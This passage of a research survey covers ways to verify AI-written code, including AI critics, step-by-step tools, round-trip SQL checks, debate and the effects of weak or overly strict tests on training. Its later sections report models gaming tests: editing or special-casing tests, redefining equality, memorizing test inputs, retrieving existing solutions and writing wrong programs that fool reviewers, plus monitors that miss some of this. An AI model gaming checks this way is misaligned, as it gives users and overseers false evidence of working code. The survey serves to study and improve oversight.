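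Splitting programs into parts helped GPT-4 judge whether its own programs were correct. On one collection of problems, its accuracy rose from 10.2% to 42.9%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because GPT-4 approved most of its wrong programs.

### Checking data analysis one step at a time

Someone analysing sales figures has no hidden tests to show whether a correction worked. Several research tools therefore let people inspect and change an analysis while the AI is still carrying it out.

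*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a tool for Excel, called PISTA. PISTA pauses after each significant change, explains what it did and why, and shows the formula and the cells affected. If the user changes a step, PISTA redoes the later ones and keeps the old version for comparison. Sixteen people with Excel experience, mostly graduate students, did one task with PISTA and one with the same AI working without pauses.

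The pauses improved people's understanding. When asked what the AI had done, participants made an average of 4.4 relevant points with PISTA and 2.9 without it, a significant difference. But they completed 53% of the required parts with PISTA and 50% without it. They found 2.1 problems per session with PISTA and 1.8 without it. This count includes problems the tool pointed out, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. The claim that people caught errors they would have missed in a final review rests mainly on what participants said.

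Participants also trusted PISTA more. One said they no longer felt the need to check as thoroughly and considered this a major advantage. It could be a disadvantage if the results are no more accurate, because people might then accept more wrong spreadsheets.

An earlier experiment with programmers had a similar outcome. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three tools. One solved the whole task at once, like an ordinary chatbot. Another first showed its assumptions about the data and a plan for the whole task, and the third showed its assumptions and code one step at a time. Participants could edit the assumptions in the last two. All 18 participants knew Python and regularly analysed data.

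The researchers chose six tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. In one, it had to list the most popular dramas with only one genre, and it counted "Unknown" as a genre. One participant found this mistake easily in the planning tool's summary of the column. Participants said when they thought a result was correct, and the researchers then told them if an error remained:

| | All at once | Whole plan first | Step by step |
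|---|---|---|---|
| Declared correct with an error left | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Never completed correctly | 1 | 2 | 4 |

People made 36 attempts with each tool. They felt significantly more in control with the two newer tools and found it easier to check the results, but the difference in overlooked errors was not significant. The results are consistent with either a useful benefit from working step by step or no benefit. Even these experienced programmers, who knew that their job was to find mistakes, declared success too early in 31 of 108 attempts.

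Larger effects appear in Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. Their tool attaches the steps of a calculation to each claim in a chatbot's answer. For a claim about South African mobile shoppers, the user would see that the AI selected mobile visits, selected visits from South Africa, and then counted how many reached each stage of a purchase. In their second experiment, 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated ten claims about an online shop, four of them wrong. A third of the participants saw the steps, a third saw Python code with its output, and a third saw only the claims. Their average ratings ran from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate):

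| | Claims only | Code and output | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw the steps were far better at telling wrong claims from correct ones, and they didn't need to program. But the tool had already checked the claims, marked each wrong one in red and highlighted the discrepancy in the steps. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people noticed the marks and believed them.

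One wrong claim was that email brought in about 45% of the traffic from customers aged 45 to 70. The figure covered customers of all ages, because the AI had left out the step that selects the age group. Without the red mark, a reader would have had to notice the missing step to catch the error. Law and colleagues did not test wrong claims shown with steps but no marks, and the marks in their experiment were always right. If a real checker failed to mark a wrong claim, the user would see the same kind of orderly steps that led people to rate correct claims at 2.79.

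## AI reviewers that point out errors to humans

Unlike the red marks in the experiment by Law and colleagues, an AI reviewer, or critic, that reads real code will miss some faults and report others that don't exist. Someone who can't read the code then has to decide whether to believe the critic or the model that wrote the program.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built from GPT-4 to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. CriticGPT quotes lines from a program and comments on what is wrong with them.

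One request was for a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program only checked whether the file's location started with the text "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir2". An owner who tested the program with one file in "/safedir" and one in "/holiday" would not notice the problem.

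To train such a critic, people have to rate its critiques, and they can't do this well if they don't know what is wrong with the program. OpenAI therefore planted bugs:

1. A paid programmer adds a subtle bug to a program by ChatGPT and describes it as if they had found it in a review.
2. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
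3. The same person rates three AI critiques alongside their own description. The ratings cover whether a critique found the planted bug and whether it invented others.
4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and OpenAI trains the critic to write critiques that this model scores highly.

Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers roughly estimated that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

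### The critic and the paid reviewers

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with human reviewers chosen from the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. The reviewers were programmers with a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

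The researchers also tested CriticGPT on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters who didn't know the source of a critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time. These mistakes favoured the humans somewhat, because a person had already caught each of them. With planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time.

The AI critiques also contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate quite high. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also invents more. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its predicted rating and number of comments. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

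Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote without it. Raters preferred them to unaided human critiques 60% of the time. The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering out bad comments, which is the part of the job non-experts are least able to do.

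A better critique doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two programs for a competition problem, without running either. Seeing critiques of both programs did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version that wrote only one critique per program, and the problems were so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them. A stronger critic might have helped, but this experiment comes closest to the choice an ordinary reviewer faces.

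Critiques can also mislead the people who read them. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious fault. Without critiques, a second person rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. They conclude that CriticGPT found hundreds of real errors. But the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to, and some raters may have believed an invented problem. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing invented bugs.

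### OpenAI's reviewer for everyday work

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained programs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a later reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. It checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI. By October 2025, it also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

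Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a few around them. Suppose a programmer changes a function to return prices in pence instead of pounds. The new lines may be correct, but if an invoicing program in another file still expects pounds, it will charge customers a hundred times too much. The Codex reviewer can search the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it this access. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

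OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the expected benefit of a comment as

```
P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm
```

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost. Suppose 80% of comments are correct, a correct one saves 60 minutes of later repairs, and a false alarm wastes 20. If a programmer can check a comment in 5 minutes, it saves 48 − 5 − 4 = 39 minutes on average. If checking takes an hour, the same comment loses 16 minutes. A non-expert may be unable to check it at all, so a reviewer that suits programmers may not suit them.

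Even an expert may need an hour to see that an AI reviewer's comment is correct. In the conference talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code and realized only after an hour of investigating that it was right. OpenAI also hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the reviewer, and they found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written and didn't maintain.

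Developers seem to like the reviewer. More than 80% of their reactions to its comments were positive, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. Neither figure measures how often the comments were right, because many people may not react at all, and a busy developer may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. OpenAI also reports that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. That would be better evidence, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

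Trębacz and colleagues consider over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review without complaints as proof that the code is safe. In her talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer in this way. She also warned that judging the reviewer by what is easy to measure could draw attention away from the worst possible failures. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews code, it might also learn to write code that gets past its own checks.

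### Translating a query back into a question

A critic that sees both the request and the code may assume the code does what was requested. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to prevent this, called round-trip critique. A fresh instance of a model sees the SQL query and the database layout, but not the user's question, and translates the query back into a question. Another model call scores this question's similarity to the original from 1 to 5, and the method accepts the query if the score is at least 4.

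Here is how this might work for the cat-and-dog request, with the queries from earlier and two simpler mistakes:

| Query | Possible translation | Does the translation reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "or" instead of "and" | Which students have a cat or a dog? | Yes |
| Leaves out the dogs | Which students have a cat? | Yes |
| Name-matching | Which first names belong to both a cat owner and a dog owner? | Yes, but the difference is easy to miss |
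| Repeating | What are the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog? | No |

People rarely mention repeated names when they ask a question, so a translation of the repeating query would probably leave them out. The error in the name-matching query could also go unnoticed if the model translated the query as "Which students have both a cat and a dog?" Alrashed and colleagues argue that an independent translation is unlikely to correct an error so exactly. However, Khatib and colleagues found that models often describe what a program is probably meant to do, which would hide the error in this way.

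Alrashed and colleagues compared round-trip critique with two other checks. In direct critique, a model sees the question and the query and judges whether they match. In synthetic execution, a model invents a small database and works out the answer to the question, and the system then runs the query to see if it gives the same answer. All three checks used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from Google. The queries came from an advanced text-to-SQL system, so the wrong ones were realistic near misses. The table shows the results in percent, and a combined check accepts a query only if every part does:

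| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5 | 6.2 |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8 | 15.8 |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5 | 16.9 |
| Round-trip and synthetic execution | 40.2 | 30.5 |
| All three | 36.4 | 32.6 |

Round-trip critique alone accepted about two thirds of the wrong queries. The paper's headline result, that verification flagged 64% of errors, comes from combining all three checks, which also rejected almost a third of the correct queries. Errors in the benchmark labels distort all these figures. After inspecting a sample by hand, Alrashed and colleagues estimated that, with correct labels, synthetic execution accepts about 41% of wrong queries and rejects only about 4% of correct ones. They did not estimate this for round-trip critique, which may also be more accurate than measured.

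The researchers also looked at ten wrong queries that had passed both round-trip critique and synthetic execution. Common faults were missing columns and overly loose conditions, such as an "or" in place of an "and". A translation ought to reveal such errors, but they can still get through. Among ten correct queries that the two checks had rejected, some contained precautions the question hadn't mentioned, such as skipping empty cells. Spider's query for the youngest person needed that precaution, so a user who trusted the rejection might discard the better query.

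### Do models miss the same errors?

A second opinion is worth little if both models make the same mistake. If two checks missed errors independently, the share of wrong queries that both accept would be the product of their separate rates. The results above allow a comparison, again in percent:

| Pair of checks | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique and round-trip | 51.0 | 60.3 |
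| Direct critique and synthetic execution | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Round-trip and synthetic execution | 39.2 | 40.2 |

Direct critique and round-trip critique both rely on a model reading the query, and they miss some of the same errors. Synthetic execution runs the query, and the errors it misses are nearly independent of those the other two miss, even though all three methods use the same model. Someone who wants a second check may therefore gain more from a different kind of check than from asking a model to read the code again.

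McAleese and colleagues trained models to predict whether a program contained a planted bug, without explaining why. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, AI critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

The model that reviews code may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. The Codex reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex. With less computation, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code. Developers made changes after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by humans. Shared blind spots would explain this pattern, but so would other causes, such as the problems left in Codex's code being harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code.

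The test could also leave out the most worrying errors. Its known problems were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. If every version of the reviewer overlooks a certain kind of bug, the test would not include bugs of that kind.

### When the critic and the author disagree

If a check rejects a query, the system can withhold the answer. The text-to-SQL system that Alrashed and colleagues tested was right 73% of the time when it answered every question. When it answered only if all three checks accepted its query, it was right 83% of the time but answered just 59% of the questions. At these rates, withholding answers is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is likely for a medical database but less so for a quick look at sales figures. When the system withholds an answer, the user also learns that something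 may be wrong and can rephrase the question.

If the system shows the disagreement instead, the user has to judge the criticism. Two of CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program show how hard this is. One comment was that the program loaded a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and the other was that it skipped a check for whether someone had tampered with the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is invented, but don't say which. The comment about tampering is correct, because the program throws away the code it would need for that check. But a user needs some knowledge of encryption to see this, and without it the two comments sound equally plausible.

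Programmers also struggle to judge criticism. In the CriticGPT study, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and agreed much more when they had a description of a planted bug. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of solutions and arguments whose errors experts have described, provides more evidence. For its programming part, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, had programmers and AI models judge arguments about whether a Python program was correct. The first two rows give scores from 0 to 1 that penalize both missed errors and false alarms:

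| Task | Best AI model | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program correct? | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Is the argument about the program sound? | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| What is wrong with a flawed argument? | 77% | 60% |
| The same, if the argument reaches the right verdict | 40% | 26% |

The last row concerns arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but give faulty reasons. Both people and models usually failed to identify the flaw in the reasoning. Their scores were low partly because an AI model graded each answer against a single expert's explanation, and experts may describe the same flaw differently. Still, such arguments are dangerous for someone who can't read code. Suppose a critic rightly rejects the name-matching query but blames the spelling of "cat". The user would ask for a new spelling, get it, and believe the problem was solved. The people in this comparison were skilled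 programmers, and non-programmers would probably find the task even harder.

Another approach is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can attack it. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one model assigned at random to defend a right or wrong answer. But McAleese and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. A debater can support a claim about a story by quoting a passage the judge can understand, but quoting code proves little to a judge who can't read it.

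For code, a debater could instead offer an input for the user to try. If the critic says the name-matching query is wrong and the author denies it, the critic can provide the table with the two Alices, and the user can see the mistake in the output. If the author replies that no two students share a first name, the user knows whether that is true. Anyone can settle the argument about "/safedir" by trying to open a file in "/safedir2". When the models disagree about what the request meant, the user can answer directly, as in VLP.

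A critic that can't produce such an input may have invented the bug, or the bug may be real but hard to trigger. A user might test the application with the race condition many times without seeing the fault, and the missing tampering check would go unnoticed unless someone altered a message. For bugs like these, the judge has to rely on the arguments. Recchia and colleagues warn that as questions get harder, debaters may turn to misleading arguments if defending the truth gives them less of an advantage. They suggest using annotated flaws like theirs to test whether a winning debater found the real error or merely persuaded the judge.

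## Training a model against the tests that reviewers write

So far, the model that writes the programs has stayed the same while people looked for better ways to check its work. When developers use the results of these checks as a reward in training, the model learns to write different programs. It can get a higher reward by writing correct programs more often, or by writing wrong programs that reviewers fail to reject.

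In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the reward is about as weak as a human reviewer's checks. The two lead researchers had also run the study on splitting programs into functions.

### A reward as weak as a reviewer

The programs were solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each problem comes with 34 tests on average, and the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed all of them. In a pilot study, reviewers checked programs mostly with tests they made up themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers.

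The researchers did not have enough human judgments of programs to train on, so they used test results instead. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the largest number of the model's early programs passed.

One of the APPS problems shows how little such a reward can require. People queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, each with a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program must work out whether everyone can get the right change. Suppose one program keeps track of the notes in the till, while another only adds up the money:

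| Notes, in order | Correct answer | Tracks the notes | Adds up the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| 25, 100 | no | no | no |
| 25, 50, 50 | no | no | yes |

In the last row, the till holds only a 50-ruble note when the third customer arrives, so the clerk can't give 25 rubles in change. If the two simplest tests were the first two rows, both programs would earn the full reward.

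The stand-in, which consisted of two easy tests, matched human judgments fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgments. The program's correctness was a weaker predictor of the reviewers' judgments, with a correlation of 0.49.

The model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which has about seven billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). It first learned to imitate correct solutions to about 2,100 problems, then trained on a similar number of problems using the reward.

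### The reviewers' judgments before and after

Wen and colleagues then had ten reviewers judge programs that the model had written for 250 problems before and after training on the reward. The reviewers were students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, and all had experience with Python. The researchers had hired 20 and dropped those who were careless or cheated in a trial round. Reviewers had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it.

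| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the training, although the programs were correct hardly more often. Their judgments were wrong 45.7% of the time, which is little better than chance. The false positive rate covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it doesn't depend on how many problems each could solve. Reviewers tried at least as hard as before, spending slightly longer on the programs written after the training (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests, with more variety.

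The programs had changed in three ways. Wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test a reviewer tried, while wrong programs from the later model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. For one problem, the earlier model put its main calculation in a separate function, where reviewers could easily find the mistake. The later model wrote nested loops without any functions, so reviewers put more effort into testing. Its program passed all their tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, which reviewers had rejected.

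Finally, the later programs contained fewer of the slips that programmers look for first. For the cinema problem, the earlier model's program checked the notes of the previous two customers, which makes no sense for someone at the front of the queue. A reviewer noticed this and rejected the program. The later model's program was also wrong, but had no such obvious slip and passed all five of the reviewer's tests.

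Non-expert reviewers would depend on tests from the start, and the short, simple examples in Hocquette and colleagues' study suggest that their tests would be no better.

### How far to trust the result

The best evidence that the weak reward caused the problem is a comparison run in which the researchers trained the model again but rewarded only programs that passed every APPS test. The model's programs became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with two tests. Reviewers' confidence also matched their accuracy better. However, reviewers judged only 160 of the 250 problems in this comparison.

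The statistical evidence for the main result is modest. Nine of the ten reviewers made more mistakes after the training, and a test on the size of the increase gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting only the direction of each reviewer's change gives somewhat stronger evidence, because chance alone would move at least nine of ten reviewers in the same direction only about 2% of the time. The increase is probably real, but ten people are too few to show how large it would be for other reviewers.

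The word "mislead" in the paper's title may also be too strong. A program that handles two simple inputs will often handle other simple inputs, so the model could pass reviewers' tests without having learned anything about reviewers. The scoring was also all or nothing, so a program that went from failing every test to passing most of them during training still counted as wrong. A reviewer who approved such a program was less mistaken than the figures suggest. But this can't explain cases like the one with nested loops, where the program that passed the reviewers' tests was the worse one.

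The training also used no human ratings. Real reviewers would each write different tests, so a program that passed one reviewer's tests might fail another's. They would notice things that tests don't measure, such as a fluent explanation, and a model could learn to exploit those. Real ratings might therefore produce a smaller effect or a larger one. The model was also small and is now old.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found more serious problems. The study also included experiments with questions about long stories, but the training software had cut most of the stories too short for the questions to be answered. When the critics repeated one of these experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, the training made answers much more accurate.

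The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. Chandna and colleagues estimate that the software cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a few dozen lines. This limit could explain why the later programs were so dense, since a long program would lose its ending and fail.

The critics did not retrain the model for programming or repeat the human study. In a longer version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The original researchers reply there that cutting off text is common in popular training software. The comparison run presumably had the same length limits, and reviewers approved fewer wrong programs from it, so the limits are unlikely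 to explain the whole effect, though they may well have made it larger.

### Passing tests without doing the job

Today's coding agents can open the tests, run them and sometimes edit them, which gives them more ways to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass by disobeying their instructions. (This is Ziqian Zhong, not the Ruiqi Zhong who worked on APEL.) The researchers changed the tests so that they contradicted the request. For example, the request might be for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. No correct program can pass that test. The researchers told the model to follow the request and leave the tests alone, so every pass meant it had disobeyed.

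Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. GPT-5 passed 76% of these when the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short, self-contained problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others added a special case for the input in the test or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. A user who saw only that all tests had passed would not know that the model had done this.

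GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The tasks were also artificial, because ordinary tests seldom contradict the request so directly.

Even without any such trick, a program can pass the visible tests and still not work properly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, so for the database, one test might combine two tables and another might group the results. Hidden tests used the features together, as a real user would.

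Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gaps (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Further attempts to improve the program did not reliably close the gap.

In one extreme case, an agent that was supposed to build a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) wrote 2,900 lines that mostly looked up memorized test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent scores well without doing what the user wants. But an honest attempt whose parts don't work together, like the program that booked separate coaches for each class, would produce the same gap.

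### What a faulty test does to training

The last two studies measured how finished models behave. During training, a faulty test also affects which programs the model will write later. Developers often use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several programs for the same problem and the tests give each a reward. Training then makes a program more or less likely according to its advantage:

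```
A_i = (r_i − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)
```

Here r_i is the reward for program *i*, and the average and standard deviation cover all the programs in the group. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like those with a positive advantage and less likely to write programs like those with a negative one.

Suppose the model writes four programs for the cinema problem. Two are correct but give their main function different names. The third only adds up the money, and the fourth crashes. The table shows the top part of the formula for three sets of tests. The weak set contains only the first two queues from the earlier table, and the strict set accepts only one function name, which was not in the request.

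| Program | Sound tests | Weak tests | Strict tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the expected name | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Correct, with another name | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Adds up the money | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Crashes | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

With the weak tests, the model learns to add up the money as much as to track the notes. With the strict tests, it learns to avoid a correct program as much as one that crashes. If the tests are so strict that all four programs fail, every program's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

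Errors that occur at random do less damage. Suppose that, with probability *p*, a fault reverses the test results for the whole group, so that every advantage changes its sign. The average advantage is then

```
(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A
```

If this happens 20% of the time, the average still has the right sign and 60% of its proper size. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried this with an eight-billion-parameter model. At error rates of up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within about one point of its score after error-free training, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be around three or four points.

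Errors from weak tests, by contrast, never average out. The program that adds up the money passes the first two rows every time, so it is wrongly rewarded every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors using 250 exercises from MBPP, the beginners' collection that Fakhoury and colleagues used for TiCoder. Zhang trained a small model on the original tests, about three per exercise, and again on a separate set of about 105 generated tests per exercise.

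The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the generated ones, and Zhang confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong. Some of the others failed only because of quirks in the generated tests. Yet the version of the model trained on more tests did only 0.2 percentage points better on new exercises than the other version, and the data make an advantage above 0.75 points unlikely. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the model had already produced the same wrong outputs before training began. It therefore seems to have kept some old mistakes without learning new ways to exploit the tests.

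Zhang's result may differ from Wen and colleagues' because Zhang used easier exercises. Three tests can catch most mistakes in a program of a few lines, while Wen and colleagues deliberately used the two easiest tests for much harder problems. Zhang also did not study whether people would find the wrong programs more convincing. Zhang trained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters for only 400 steps and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

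*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found serious damage in another experiment. When the researchers mixed in problems with weak tests, the model's accuracy suddenly dropped midway through training. When they instead mixed in problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, the model stopped improving early. They suspect that tests that were too strict made it abandon correct methods. However, the weakly tested problems came from unfiltered data, and other faults in that data may have contributed to the drop.

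### Tests that reject correct programs

Strict tests are common even in collections that experts have reviewed. To create SWE-bench Verified, engineers checked 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people per problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. This is 16% of the whole collection, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out problems that o3 solved reliably.

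In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request. A program that did everything the user wanted but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One request described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults, so a model that did exactly as asked would fail.

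A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the answer before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the request did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. If developers used this test as a reward, they would train the model to remember published code instead of working from the request.

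OpenAI recommended another collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least an eighth of those passes were on broken tasks.

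Some of the broken tasks had weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Weak tests may be easier to overlook because they don't cause a visible failure. One collection can have both faults. In an audit that Zhang cites, Rajan examined tasks from SWE-bench Verified and another collection and found that 25% to 28.5% of them accepted at least one wrong solution.

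These collections are meant for measuring models, but developers build training tasks in much the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team behind the Qwen models does this. Software takes a past change to a project on GitHub and uses the original description as the request and the programmer's tests as the reward. The tests may check for things that the programmers agreed on in private conversations and left out of the description.

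The Qwen team had an AI agent look for such faults. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms, its best version scored 0.81 at judging whether the tests matched the request, and versions of it scored over 0.9 at judging whether the request was clear. Removing the tasks it flagged improved the trained model's results on two collections and made little difference on a third. Faults were much more common among tasks the model never solved, so developers who keep such tasks because they look difficult may be keeping many impossible ones.

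### Better tests and closer monitoring

Adding more tests to make up for weak ones can make the set too strict, so that it rejects correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding generated tests and checking them against programs already marked as correct. For one problem, the new tests caught many wrong programs and rejected almost no correct ones. For others, the tests used inputs that the request didn't allow, like a 30-ruble note in the cinema program, and correct programs failed too. TiCoder's users can answer "undefined" in such a case. An automatic filter relies on the programs marked as correct, so if many of them share a mistake, it may discard a test that reveals the mistake.

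Hiding the tests stops an agent from editing them or copying their answers. Zhong and colleagues found in experiments with contradictory tests that this reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Giving the agents read-only access avoided most of that loss, but they could still add special cases for the tests. Hiding tests doesn't make them catch more errors, so the program that adds up the money would pass the first two rows even if the model had never seen them.

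Developers can also monitor how an agent reaches its solution. The Qwen team found that its agent retrieved existing solutions in about 4% of training attempts. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would reinforce retrieval. The team used its filter for faulty tasks and also monitored the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the agent solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, a monitor can only count the tricks it recognizes. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% in larger projects.

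A wrong program that involves no trick is even harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity as the model processes a program. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained on two simple tests.

Agents can also report a faulty test instead of working around it. With loose instructions, GPT-5 passed up to 92% of short problems with contradictory tests. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the request, its pass rate fell to 1%. In larger projects, similar instructions only reduced the rate from 66% to 54%, but letting the agent end the task and ask for human help reduced it to 9%. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus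 4.1. A non-expert could often resolve such a conflict without reading code, for example by deciding whether the program should treat 7 as a prime number.
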